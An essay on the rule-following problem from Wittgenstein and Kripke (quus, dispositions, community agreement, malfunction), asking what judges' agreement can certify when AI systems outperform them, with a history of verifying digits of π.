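# Community agreement as the standard of correct rule-following, and what happens to it when AI systems outperform their judges

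## What it is for a community to decide that a rule was followed

Rule-following is the philosophical problem of what makes one application of a rule correct and another a mistake. The modern discussion starts from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), especially sections 138 to 242 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). According to one family of answers, called practice-based accounts, what counts as following a rule correctly depends on a shared practice of applying it and correcting mistakes. This works well in a classroom or a chess club, where the judges know the rule at least as well as the person they are judging. But some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now calculate, prove theorems or play games better than anyone available to judge them, and give reasons for their answers that nobody can fully check. It is much less clear what the judges' agreement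 is worth in these cases.

A rule, in the sense used here, sorts an open-ended range of actions into right and wrong ones. "Add 2" is a rule, and each step in following it is one application, so someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 applies it once more by writing 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) would say that 10 "accords" with the rule and 13 does not. Word meanings work the same way. Calling an American postbox "blue" accords with the word's meaning, but calling a ripe tomato "blue" does not. In each case, people learn the rule from a few examples, but it covers far more steps than anyone has ever taken.

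Section 185 of the *Philosophical Investigations* illustrates this with a pupil who has learned to continue number series and has passed tests up to 1000. Told to carry on adding 2, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he replies that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". The teacher will want to say that she meant 1002 all along. In one sense she did, since she would have said "1002" if anyone had asked her. But she never went through the step from 1866 to 1868, or any of the infinitely many others, so it is hard to see how her act of meaning could have contained them.

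### The regress of interpretations

Explaining the order doesn't guarantee that the pupil will follow it as intended. If the teacher tells him to write the next number but one each time, he may still write 1004 after 1000, because past 1000 he takes "next but one" as everybody else takes "next but three". She can explain "next but one" as well, but he can also take that explanation in an unintended way. If every application of a rule first needed an interpretation, that interpretation would need its own, and nobody would ever write a number. According to §198 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Section 201 concludes that if every action can be made to accord with the rule on some interpretation and to conflict with it on another, there is neither accord nor conflict.

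Wittgenstein rejects the conclusion that rules bind nobody. In the same section he calls the paradox a misunderstanding, restricts the word "interpretation" to replacing one expression of a rule with another, and concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. People show this grasp in what they do when they obey the rule or go against it. His example is a signpost. A walker turns left at it because she has been trained to react that way, but training alone explains only what causes her to turn. She counts as going by the sign because signposts have a regular use, a custom, and she takes part in it.

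This position lies between two mistakes, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom named "regulism" and "regularism" (Sambrotta 2026, *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*). Regulism holds that following a rule means consulting an explicit rule at every step, which leads straight into the regress. Regularism holds that following a rule is just behaving regularly, which leaves no room for a regular mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and regularism would have to count that answer as correct.

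A problem similar to the regress arises in practice. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a list of general principles given to an AI system leaves many particular decisions open, so someone has to use judgement to settle each one.

### Seeming right and being right

A custom also gives a person a standard she could not give herself, one that separates following a rule from thinking she is following it. Wittgenstein draws this distinction in §202 of the *Philosophical Investigations* and argues for it in §258 with the example of a man who writes "S" in a diary each day he has a certain sensation. The man has no definition of "S" that he could share with anyone, only his memory of the first occasion. If he misremembers it, nothing could reveal the error when he next writes "S", because whatever seems right to him will count as right. Wittgenstein thinks the word "right"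 has no use where nothing could separate seeming right from being right, which is a stronger objection than that the diarist might be unreliable.

Checking one memory against another would not help the diarist, because a justification has to appeal to something independent. A traveller unsure of a departure time can call to mind the page of the timetable, but this helps him only because a real timetable exists against which someone could test his memory. The diarist has no equivalent of the timetable, so according to §265 he is like a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said is true.

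### Agreement in judgements

Other people are the natural candidate for an independent check on whether someone has followed a rule. In §208 the teacher shows the pupil a pattern, lets him continue it, and guides him by expressing agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. Most of the time this works so well that nobody notices it. Mathematicians, for example, do not come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule (§240).

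In §241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined objector then asks whether human agreement decides what is true and what is false. Wittgenstein replies that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is agreement "in form of life" and not in opinions. He adds in §242 that communication needs agreement in judgements as well as in definitions, and compares it with measuring. Two carpenters may define a metre in the same words, but if they got different lengths every time they measured the same board, however often they remeasured, what they were doing would hardly count as measuring. Once the practice is in place, though, carpenters settle the length of a board by measuring it rather than by agreeing on it, so one of them can be wrong and the other can show him with the tape.

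These sections make agreement a condition for there being rules at all, but they do not include the further claim that agreement about a particular step makes that step correct. That claim is the community-agreement criterion. In its simplest form, an application of a rule is correct when competent members of the community agree with it, or would agree if they considered it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke made a related criterion famous in 1982, in reply to a sceptic who asks why "plus" does not mean a deviant function called "quus". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke writes that a community may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with its own "in enough cases, especially the simple ones".

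Appealing to agreement is attractive because anyone can see whether a class accepts 1002 or 1004, and because agreement gives each member of the class a standard beyond how things strike him. Philosophers who look inside the pupil's mind for the fact that makes 1002 correct find a feeling, an image or a formula, and each of these can be interpreted in a deviant way, just as the original order could. They can say instead that understanding "add 2" is a basic state of its own kind, but Kripke complained that this leaves the state completely mysterious.

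Many philosophers who treat practice as central still don't make community agreement the criterion of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Miller holds that training in a custom enables a person to apply a rule without interpreting it, but denies that anyone can explain the custom in more basic terms, such as how many people agree. Claudine Verheggen thinks that having a language requires having communicated with other people, but not using words with the same meanings as they do. The word "competent" is also a weakness in the criterion. If the community identifies its competent members by their agreement with everyone else, the criterion is circular. If it identifies them in some other way, whether a rule was followed depends partly on that method.

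### Answer, reason and process

Even where the criterion works, the question "Was the rule applied correctly?" can mean three different things. Suppose a teacher sets 952 ÷ 7, and a pupil hands in 136 with her working.

The teacher can check whether the *answer* is right without looking at the working. She multiplies 136 by 7 and gets 952.

She can also ask whether the stated *reason*, here the working, supports the answer. Seven goes into 9 once, with 2 left over. Bringing down the 5 makes 25, and 7 goes into 25 three times, with 4 left over. Bringing down the 2 makes 42, and 7 goes into 42 six times. Every step is correct. If the pupil had instead written 5 as the remainder from 25, and then carelessly written 42 on the next line instead of the 52 that follows from her remainder, the two mistakes would cancel out. The answer would still be 136, but the working would no longer support it.

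The teacher can also ask about the process, that is, whether the pupil reached 136 by the working on the page. The pupil might have read the number off a calculator and filled in flawless steps afterwards, and the page would look the same. A stated reason is faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer, so correct working alone does not establish faithfulness. To find out, the teacher has to watch the pupil at work, or set her another division in a room without calculators. The teacher can learn more about a pupil's method from wrong answers than from right ones. A child who gives 28 for 19 + 19 and 52 for 27 + 35 is almost certainly dropping the carry, but every sound method of adding gives the same number, so the teacher can learn little from a right answer about which method the child used.

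Asking what process someone used does not require a mysterious inner fact. In §179 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, a pupil suddenly says "Now I know how to go on" and continues a series correctly, although he has not thought of a formula. Wittgenstein says that in certain circumstances people would still say that he knew. No particular mental event has to occur for someone to be following a rule. Whether a girl used a calculator is a more ordinary question, which has an answer whatever one thinks about meaning.

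Wittgenstein also noticed cases in which an answer can be checked but the reason for it cannot. Section 236 mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but cannot say how. In §270, the diarist finds that a manometer shows his blood pressure rising whenever he writes "S", and from then on he can announce a rise without using the apparatus. His announcements are useful whether or not he has identified the sensation correctly, and the manometer confirms them without testing that identification.

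### Where agreement runs out

A case is checkable if the judges can settle it without relying on the system or pupil they are judging. This depends on who the judges are, so 952 ÷ 7 is checkable for the teacher but not for a classmate who has yet to learn multiplication. Just as you can't confirm a newspaper report by reading a second copy of the same paper, you can't check a calculator's answer by asking the same calculator whether it was right.

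A system is superhuman on a task when it outperforms the best human judges of that task, whatever its abilities elsewhere. People may still be able to check its answers. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but a patient person with a pencil can check any of its products. Sometimes checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find the two primes that multiply to 8,051, but anyone told "83 and 97" can confirm the answer in a minute. The problem arises when a system's answers are better than any the judges could produce and the judges cannot check them.

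Agreement can certify that a rule was applied correctly only where the judges can tell a correct application from an incorrect one. A panel given an answer it cannot assess, with forty pages of reasoning attached, may decline to give a verdict, and then the criterion gives no result. Or its members may all agree because the reasoning reads well or because the system has been right before. Their agreement is genuine, but they would also have agreed if this answer had been wrong. Like the diarist on his own, the group cannot tell an answer that is right from one that only seems right. The system's past successes are some evidence, but they come from cases the judges could check, and the pupil of §185 also had a clean record on such cases until he went past 1000.

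A defender of the criterion can use its "would agree" clause to appeal to what the judges would say with more time, memory and skill. That moves the standard from actual people to imaginary ones, and someone then has to say which improvements would leave the imaginary judges following the same rule. It also raises the question of whether a whole community can be wrong about its own rule, and the digits of π are the best test of that.

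### Whether language models follow rules at all

Some philosophers would object that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cannot follow rules at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from two premises. The first is that words have a definite meaning on an occasion only through the speaker's intentions. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means an animal or sports equipment. The second is that language models, which learn from text alone, cannot have intentions of the right kind. A common reply is that a model could borrow its meanings from the community whose words it reproduces, just as people can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that when Sita merely passes on someone else's remark about a bat, the earlier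 speaker's intention determines what she reports.

Sambrotta reaches a similar conclusion by looking at practice. He argues that human learners become answerable for what they say, open to challenge and obliged to correct themselves, while language models only conform to statistical patterns, even when developers train them with human feedback. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) adds that a finite record of past uses fits endlessly many rules, so a model built from such a record alone cannot have captured the meaning. But a child's lessons are finite too, so anyone who uses this argument against models needs another way to distinguish the child, such as the answerability Sambrotta describes. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), by contrast, find in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that the theory of meaning developed by Brandom,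 on whom Sambrotta also relies, fits the way these models work. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), which studies artificial agents that develop their own signals, holds that whether such agents "follow" a rule or merely "accord with" it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the structural facts are the same either way.

The problem of certification is also the same whether or not a chatbot's outputs have meaning. Suppose the "136" on its screen means nothing in itself. The person who asked for 952 ÷ 7 will still read it as a number, and that number is right or wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves grant that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such outputs. The printed steps, read in the ordinary way, either support the number or don't. Whether the machine's computation went through those steps is a causal question, and answering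 it doesn't require a theory of meaning. If anything, the problem is harder if the sceptics are right. A teacher who doubts her pupil's working can hold the pupil responsible for it, whereas on Sambrotta's view there is usually no identifiable person who bears responsibility for a chatbot's stated reasons.

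## Kripke's adder and the sums nobody can compute

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) uses as its main example a sum that any schoolchild can do. Jones has to add 68 and 57. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and the carried 1 to get 12, so her answer is 125. Suppose that every number she has added until today was smaller than 57. Everyone has some such limit, since each person has done only finitely many sums, and Kripke picks a low one to keep the example easy.

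A sceptic now tells Jones that she should have answered 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. His claim is that she has always used "plus" and "+" for a function called quus, which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says that she should answer 5 if she wants to keep using "+" as she always has, and that she wrote 125 only because she got confused. Kripke grants that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks her to name that fact.

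The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 is the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is correct in the arithmetical sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and in a "meta-linguistic" sense because "+", as Jones uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic accepts the arithmetic and disputes only the claim about what Jones's "+" stands for.

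### The search for a fact about Jones

Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, explains that Kripke's sceptic lets Jones remember everything she has ever done, said, thought or felt. An ordinary sceptic about memory or other minds says that people's powers are too weak to reach the facts. Kripke's sceptic grants Jones perfect access to everywhere a fact about meaning could lie, so if she still cannot justify her claim about what she meant, there was no such fact. He asks about her past meaning only because he needs her present words in order to talk to her. The same argument then applies to her present meaning, since tomorrow she will remember all of today and still be unable to say what she meant.

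Jones cannot appeal to her past answers, because the sceptic designed quus to fit them. She may reply that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic suggests that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that a heap made by joining two others always comes to 5 if one of them had 57 marbles or more. Explaining "count" would only restart the regress of interpretations.

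Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that the problem applies to all linguistic expressions. Wright works it through for "green". A thing is "grue" if it is green and the date is before a certain New Year's Day, or if it is blue and the date is later. A speaker who wants to show that she meant green and not grue might remember once thinking that "green" could never keep applying to a thing only because it had changed colour. That seems to exclude grue, but it does so only if by "colour" she meant colour and not "schmolor", where a thing that turns from green to blue on that New Year's Day keeps the same schmolor. Wright adds that it would be odd in any case if her knowledge of what she meant depended on her having happened to think of this.

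Many philosophers look for the missing fact in Jones's dispositions, her tendencies to respond in certain ways. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, Jones would have said "125" if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, and on this view that is why she meant addition then. This rules out the version of quus that departs from addition at 57. Kripke still thinks the view fails, and commentators call his objections the finitude, error and normativity problems.

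The finitude problem is that Jones has no disposition to answer questions about some numbers, because they are so long that she would die before she had read them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. A defender of the dispositional account may appeal to what Jones would answer under ideal conditions, with a much longer life and a brain stuffed with extra matter. Kripke replies that nobody has any idea what she would do in that state. She might go insane, or start to behave in a quus-like way. If the defender says instead that she would be able to carry out her intentions about "+", he has assumed the intention he was supposed to explain.

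The error problem is the same one regularism faced with Smith, who always forgets to carry. If she means by "+" whatever function matches her dispositions, her answer of 28 to 19 + 19 is correct. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only the answers that a speaker is stably disposed to give in normal situations, when she is not drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a clear-headed Jones who always gives the sum may still mean addition and be answering correctly, or mean something else and be answering incorrectly. It is hard to see how describing her as unimpaired could rule out the second possibility without saying what she means.

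The normativity problem would remain even if someone could predict every answer Jones will ever give, because predicting her answers does not establish which answers she ought to give. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, takes normativity to be a new name for the familiar point that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. People should be able to read off the correct uses of "+" from whatever fact gives it its meaning. They cannot read them off from a disposition, because people can be disposed to make mistakes. In Martin Kusch's stricter reading of Kripke, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meaning addition has to justify how Jones usually reaches 125 as well as the number itself.

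### What the community licenses

Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable". His response, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is a "sceptical solution" on which no fact about Jones makes her mean addition, but talk of meaning doesn't need such a fact. Philosophers have often explained a sentence by its truth conditions, the facts that would make it true. Kripke instead asks about its assertability conditions, which are when people may properly say it, and how saying it is useful to them.

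Under the condition quoted earlier, Jones can be said to mean addition if her answers agree with her community's in enough cases, especially simple ones. The same passage allows for mistakes, but her wrong answers should not often be bizarre, as 5 is for 68 + 57, and even when she slips she should seem to be using the same procedure as everyone else. If she writes 115, her teacher can see that she forgot to carry the 1 and will correct her, but if she writes 5, the teacher will wonder whether she has understood addition at all.

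Kripke uses a grocer to illustrate the point of calling someone an adder or a counter. The grocer receives a slip reading "five red apples", recites the numerals up to five and hands over an apple at each. Customers need to know whom they can deal with, and they use these words for someone they expect to add or count as they would. Someone who has lived alone since birth cannot qualify in this way, since he has only his own confidence to go by. That is how Kripke arrives at Wittgenstein's rejection of a private language.

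The community licenses Jones herself, and the licence covers far more sums than anyone has tested. Her neighbours have checked her on a few dozen. Once they accept her as someone who adds, they let her keep the shop's accounts without redoing every column. Suppose she totals a long bill and gets 4,713. If Jones means addition by "plus", she was trying to find the sum of the items, but she may not have found it. In the encyclopedia's terms, the licence settles the meta-linguistic question but not the arithmetical one, so somebody has to add up the bill again to certify 4,713.

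Around pages 111 and 112 of his book, Kripke warns against reading him as saying that the value of "plus" for two numbers is by definition whatever nearly everyone would answer. That would be a theory of truth conditions, in effect the dispositional theory applied to the community instead of Jones, and it would face at least some of the same objections. His own account implies only that when everyone agrees on an answer, nobody will feel justified in calling it wrong.

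The community-agreement criterion therefore has two versions. In the truth-condition version, 125 is correct because people agree on it, or would agree. In the assertability version, agreement entitles people to call 125 correct and to call Jones an adder, but they may all be mistaken. Kripke's solution is the second version, though people often cite him for the first.

The assertability version is itself open to the sceptic's challenge. It relies on a rule, "Say that Jones means addition only if her answers agree with ours", and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule rather than "only if her answers agree with ours before 2050, or disagree with ours afterwards". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this objection, due to Boghossian and others. An account that denies all facts about what accords with a rule seems to need such facts to say when people may properly assert anything.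 Wright also doubts that the sceptical solution is coherent. George Wilson replies that there can still be facts about meaning, because Kripke's argument refutes only one picture of them, in which a speaker must single out addition beforehand as the standard for her sign. Others dispute this reply. Communities plainly do test people on easy sums and then trust them with others. The disagreement is over whether that practice could be all there is to meaning addition.

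### Moving the point of divergence

Anyone can expose the original quus by asking Jones for 68 + 57. Nothing obliges the sceptic to leave the divergence at 57, however, and he can put it where no question will ever reach:

x quus y = 5, if x and y each have more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits and no shorter description that anyone could write down

x quus y = x + y, otherwise

The visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write out such a number even with one atom for each digit. A number can be larger than the number of atoms and still be easy to add. For example, 10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 digits, so a person could add it by hand to another number of that length. The clause about descriptions is needed because a few of the very long numbers have a shorthand. Anyone can double 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰ by writing "2 ×" in front of it. Almost no numbers of that length have a shorthand that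 would fit in the universe, so the sceptic can concede the few that do.

Every sum that anyone has done or ever will do, with or without a computer, fits this new quus. Bringing in the rest of the community doesn't help. Other people can catch Jones's slips and, by sharing out the columns, do longer sums than she could alone, but even together they have no response to numbers that none of them could read. Simon Blackburn made this objection to Kripke, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. If Jones's dispositions are too finite to settle which function she means, so are her whole community's, and their agreement fits both functions.

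People do accept some things about very long numbers because they accept general laws, such as x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 for every x and y. Quus breaks this law. For two numbers in the sceptic's range, x quus y is 5, so (x quus y) + 1 is 6, but x quus (y + 1) is still 5. Kripke's sceptic has a reply to the objection that a community that holds to the law cannot mean quus. He treats the law as one more instruction, which nobody has ever applied outside the range in which quus and addition agree. He will suggest that by "every number" people meant every number that somebody could write down or describe.

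The truth-condition version of the criterion handles these sums badly. If people were asked to add two numbers from the sceptic's range, they would give no answer, because they would die before they finished writing down the first number. If the correct answer is whatever the community would give, these sums have no correct answer, although most people would say that each has exactly one. A defender can imagine a community with vast brains and endless time, but then faces the objection Kripke made about Jones. Either nobody knows what such people would say, or the defender has stipulated that they would go on adding.

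The assertability version remains tenable because it doesn't hold that agreement determines the sum. But it doesn't settle which answer is right for sums nobody can compute either, because nobody is ever in a position to properly call a particular answer right. There is also no wider community that could entitle a community to its answers in the way that it entitles its members to theirs.

### Whether anything else could fix the rule

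Blackburn resisted the conclusion that Jones's meaning is indeterminate by pointing out that ordinary dispositions cover endlessly many situations. A glass in a London kitchen would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. He suggested that Jones is likewise disposed to accept whatever answer she would reach by repeating her existing procedures often enough. In 2015 Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and remain the same glass, whereas Jones could not add two of the inaccessible numbers and remain the same Jones, since she might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say this means she has the ability to be world champion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Boghossian's argument.

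The comparison with chess is a little unfair to Blackburn. Champion chess calls for abilities that Jones lacks, whereas a long sum consists of columns, each as easy as the ones she already does. But she does not do them perfectly. Even if she slipped in only one column out of every 10⁵⁰, she would slip about 10⁵⁰ times in a sum with 10¹⁰⁰ columns, so her answer would almost certainly not be the sum. Blackburn has to set the slips aside, which requires knowing which of her responses are slips.

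David Lewis looked for the answer outside Jones. In 1983 he argued that some functions are more natural than others, and so more eligible for people to mean. Adding is a way of going on as before when the numbers get big, while quadding is, in his words, "worse by a disjunction". His answer still applies if the sceptic moves the point where the two functions diverge to numbers with 10¹⁰⁰ digits, because quadding still contains the disjunction. Boghossian objects that naturalness was meant to explain likeness among physical things and laws of nature, and he sees no obvious way of extending it to mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives another objection from Kripke and Wright, that Jones knows immediately that 125 fits what she meant, without working it out from a theory about which functions are natural.

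James Shaw's version, published in 2023, does without Lewis's metaphysics. On his account, Jones means addition because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation, in the everyday sense of "regular", of the "clearly good applications" that people make. This gives agreement a believable role, since people agree on the easy sums and regularity extends the rule to sums that nobody will ever do. But somebody has to pick out the good applications first. If we started from the answers of a child who never carries, the most regular continuation would be a function without carrying. And if Shaw is right, an answer to a very long sum is correct because it continues the pattern, whether or not anyone could ever agree with it.

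Some philosophers, John McDowell among them, refuse to explain Jones's meaning in more basic terms. Boghossian ended his 1989 survey with a similar view, that facts about meaning are real, irreducible and independent of anyone's judgement. By 2015 he was using the finitude problem to support it. If what Jones means is determinate for inaccessible numbers, and the non-semantic facts about her don't determine it, then her meaning must be something beyond those facts. Kripke had objected that nobody can conceive of a finite state that can't be interpreted in some quus-like way. Even if Boghossian is right and Jones is in a state that settles every sum, her neighbours still have to find out that she is in it by giving her easy sums. The licence is then their evidence about her meaning, but they still can't use it to check whether 4,713 is the total of the bill.

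### Machines and what counts as a breakdown

The sceptic said nobody could produce a finite thing that embodies the whole of addition, but a calculating machine might seem to be one. Kripke discussed the idea in a long footnote to his book and again in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) explains from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. The lecture begins with finite automata, idealised machines with a fixed amount of memory. They can add numbers of any length with only two internal states, because a machine that reads two numbers one column at a time from the right has to store only whether it is carrying a 1. They cannot multiply numbers of any length, because the memory required grows with the numbers.

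The table of instructions for a two-state adder covers every sum, including those in the sceptic's range, and never wrongly produces a 5. But the table is an abstract program, and someone has to read it. A physical machine built to follow it will sometimes jam or lose a charge, and will eventually stop working for good, so its actual behaviour never matches addition over all numbers. Burgess makes the point with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. If N is large enough, every product anyone ever gets from a machine also fits nultiplication.

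Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property, which Burgess regards as the most important point of the lecture. Kripke is answering the natural reply that the machine would give the right answer every time if it never malfunctioned. A machine malfunctions when it does something other than what it is supposed to do, so it can malfunction only *as an implementation of* a certain program. Suppose a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display shows "E" when someone enters 99,999,999 + 1. It has failed as an adder, but the same circuits work perfectly as a device that adds up to eight digits and shows "E" after that.

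Nobody worries about this with calculators, because their manufacturer intended them to add and printed a manual explaining what "E" means. If a calculator had fallen from the sky, there would be no such intention to appeal to, and examining its parts would not reveal which of its outputs were faults. Burgess notes that one cannot ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. Asking Jones doesn't settle the matter either, because she will reply that she is doing what she calls "multiplying", and the sceptic's question was what she means by that. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* disputes the argument, defending the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function and maintaining that this account can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity.

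Even if that defence works in theory, in practice people usually decide what counts as a breakdown by asking what the designers intended. This is harder with a language model that learned arithmetic in training. Its developers want it to give correct sums, so they can call a wrong answer such as 115 a fault. But no engineer wrote the procedure it uses to add, so they have no intended steps to compare with its actual ones. Before they can say that a stage of the computation went wrong, experiments must show what the stages are and someone must decide what they ought to be.

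### A licence earned on easy sums

Kripke singled out simple cases for good reason. Almost everyone gets 2 + 3 right, so a person who keeps answering 7 probably has a different rule in mind. On a sum with forty columns, disagreement usually means that someone made a mistake. Easy sums are therefore a good test of which rule a person is following, but a poor test of how often she gets hard sums right.

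Suppose that Jones carries properly and understands addition as well as anyone, but gets one column in a thousand wrong, at random. She will answer about 99.8 per cent of two-column sums correctly and will pass any reasonable test. On sums with a thousand columns, she will be right only about 37 per cent of the time. Her neighbours are right to say that she means addition, rather than something like quus. But anyone who took this as a guarantee that her answers are correct would be wrong about most of her thousand-column sums.

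For a person like Jones, this does little harm. Most of the sums in her working life resemble the ones on which her neighbours tested her, and when a long one matters, somebody else can redo it. But when people use a system mainly for cases they cannot handle themselves, they license it on the small part of its work that they can check and rely on it for the rest, including cases that nobody can redo. For such a system, it is also harder to apply the requirement that mistakes look like slips in a familiar procedure, because the judges have to recognise a mistake before they can ask what kind it is.

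A departure from the rule does no harm on the sums in the sceptic's range, because nobody will ever need them. It matters much more in cases that the system handles every day and its judges cannot follow. A departure could really happen there, since training on easy cases might produce a system that goes wrong on hard ones, as the pupil of §185 did past 1000.

A community can also withdraw a licence. A grocer who hands over five apples for every order above fifty-six will soon lose his, because his customers count the apples. If nobody else can work out most of the cases a system handles, then most of its answers could never lead the community to withdraw its licence, however wrong they were.

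## Digits of π that no person could work out

The rule for the digits of π is as strict as the rule for addition, but machines have computed almost all the known digits. Wittgenstein wrote about π shortly before machines began this work. In §352 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined speaker insists that the group "7777" either occurs somewhere in the decimal expansion or does not, as if God could see the whole series and people only its start. Wittgenstein doubts that this picture gives the speaker's words much content. In §516 he notes that people seem to understand the question of whether 7777 occurs. They can show what it means for 415 to occur, since it appears in 3.14159, and he suggests that their understanding of the question about 7777 reaches only as far as such explanations.

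When Wittgenstein asked whether four sevens in a row occur in π, nobody had as many as a thousand correct digits. They do occur, and OEIS's *A050286*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, puts the first run at the 1,589th decimal place. George Reitwiesner and his colleagues passed that point in 1949, when they calculated 2,037 places on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Wittgenstein's book came out four years later, so the answer was already available when most readers first saw the question.

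The same entry puts the first run of nine sevens at place 24,658,601 and the first run of fifteen at place 46,970,519,777,308. Nobody knows whether there is a run of a hundred. As Eurasia Review's *Pi* explains, mathematicians suspect that π is normal, which means that every block of digits turns up as often in the long run as it would in a random sequence. If π is normal, a hundred sevens occur in a row somewhere. The fact that its digits never end or settle into a repeating pattern does not guarantee such a run, since the same is true of 0.1010010001…, with one more zero each time, which contains no sevens. A search could find a run of a hundred sevens, but it could never show that there is none.

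Mathematicians have a procedure that would produce the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place of π after a finite number of steps. There are far too many steps for any person or computer to carry out, so unless somebody discovers a much faster method, nobody will ever know that digit.

### Seventy years of wrong digits

*The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) describes how William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, calculated π by hand. He used John Machin's formula, π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), which turns the problem into long sums of fractions. He calculated each morning and checked his work each afternoon. After nearly two and a half years he had 607 decimal places, which he published in 1853, and by 1873 he had extended them to 707. Erwin Engert, who calculated a hundred places by hand, estimates that Shanks's work would fill over 5,000 pages.

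The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that only 44 of the first 607 calculated digits of π were sevens, while an even spread would give about 61. Random sequences are uneven too, so he could not tell whether the shortage meant anything.

The shortage of sevens in Shanks's digits was partly due to an error. In the mid-1940s D. F. Ferguson recalculated π with a different formula, π = 12 arctan(1/4) + 4 arctan(1/20) + 4 arctan(1/1985), and found that Shanks had gone wrong at the 528th place, which made the last 180 of his 707 digits worthless. The rest of the shortage was chance, since the correct first 607 digits contain only 50 sevens. Shanks's afternoon checks had not caught the mistake, and for some seventy years nobody else had redone the work. Mathematicians accepted his digits because he was careful and they had no others.

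### How a record is verified

The record is now 314 trillion digits. The technology site StorageReview calculated them on a single server between 31 July and 18 November 2025, and Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) recognises the result. Reading the digits aloud at one a second would take about ten million years.

StorageReview used y-cruncher, a program by Alexander Yee, who also keeps the list of records. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* sets out his rules. The basic rule, which is decades older than the program, is that a record counts only if two computationally independent methods give the same digits. Two methods are independent if an error in either would almost certainly make it fail or give a different result from the other. Suppose someone calculates the square root of π twice, using a different formula for π each time but the same square-root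 routine. A bug in that routine would make both results wrong in the same way, so their agreement would not show that they were correct. Yee admits that the line between independent and dependent methods is not well defined, and he decides doubtful cases himself.

For most constants, the second calculation takes about as much work as the first. In January 2020, Seungmin Kim's 600 billion digits of the Euler–Mascheroni constant went on the list as unverified after a 145-day run. They became a record that May, after a second run of 104 days.

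There is a shortcut for π. In 1996 David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published a method for finding a digit of π in base 16 (hexadecimal) without finding the digits before it. A simpler case shows how this is possible. To find the 101st decimal place of 1/7, multiply by 10¹⁰⁰, which moves that place to just after the decimal point. Everything in front of the point is now irrelevant, so all that matters is the remainder when 10¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7. A few small multiplications are enough to show that this is 4. Since 4/7 is 0.571…, the 101st decimal place of 1/7 is 5. The formula of Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe makes the same trick work for π, because it is a sum of simple fractions, each divided by a power of 16:

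π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], for k = 0, 1, 2, …

A record attempt therefore consists of one long calculation with another formula, usually one found by the Chudnovsky brothers, followed by a short calculation of its last hexadecimal digits. For the 300-trillion-digit record of April 2025, the main run took 225 days and the check took 6.14 hours. The check can also use separate software. According to Numberworld's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi*, the main calculation for that 2013 run used a new version of y-cruncher, while the check used the program from the previous record.

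Checking the last digits can confirm the earlier ones only because of how the main calculation works. Yee accepts this shortcut only for the program's built-in formulas, which include a final step to ensure that an error anywhere carries through to the end. Further checks cover the conversion from base 16 to decimal.

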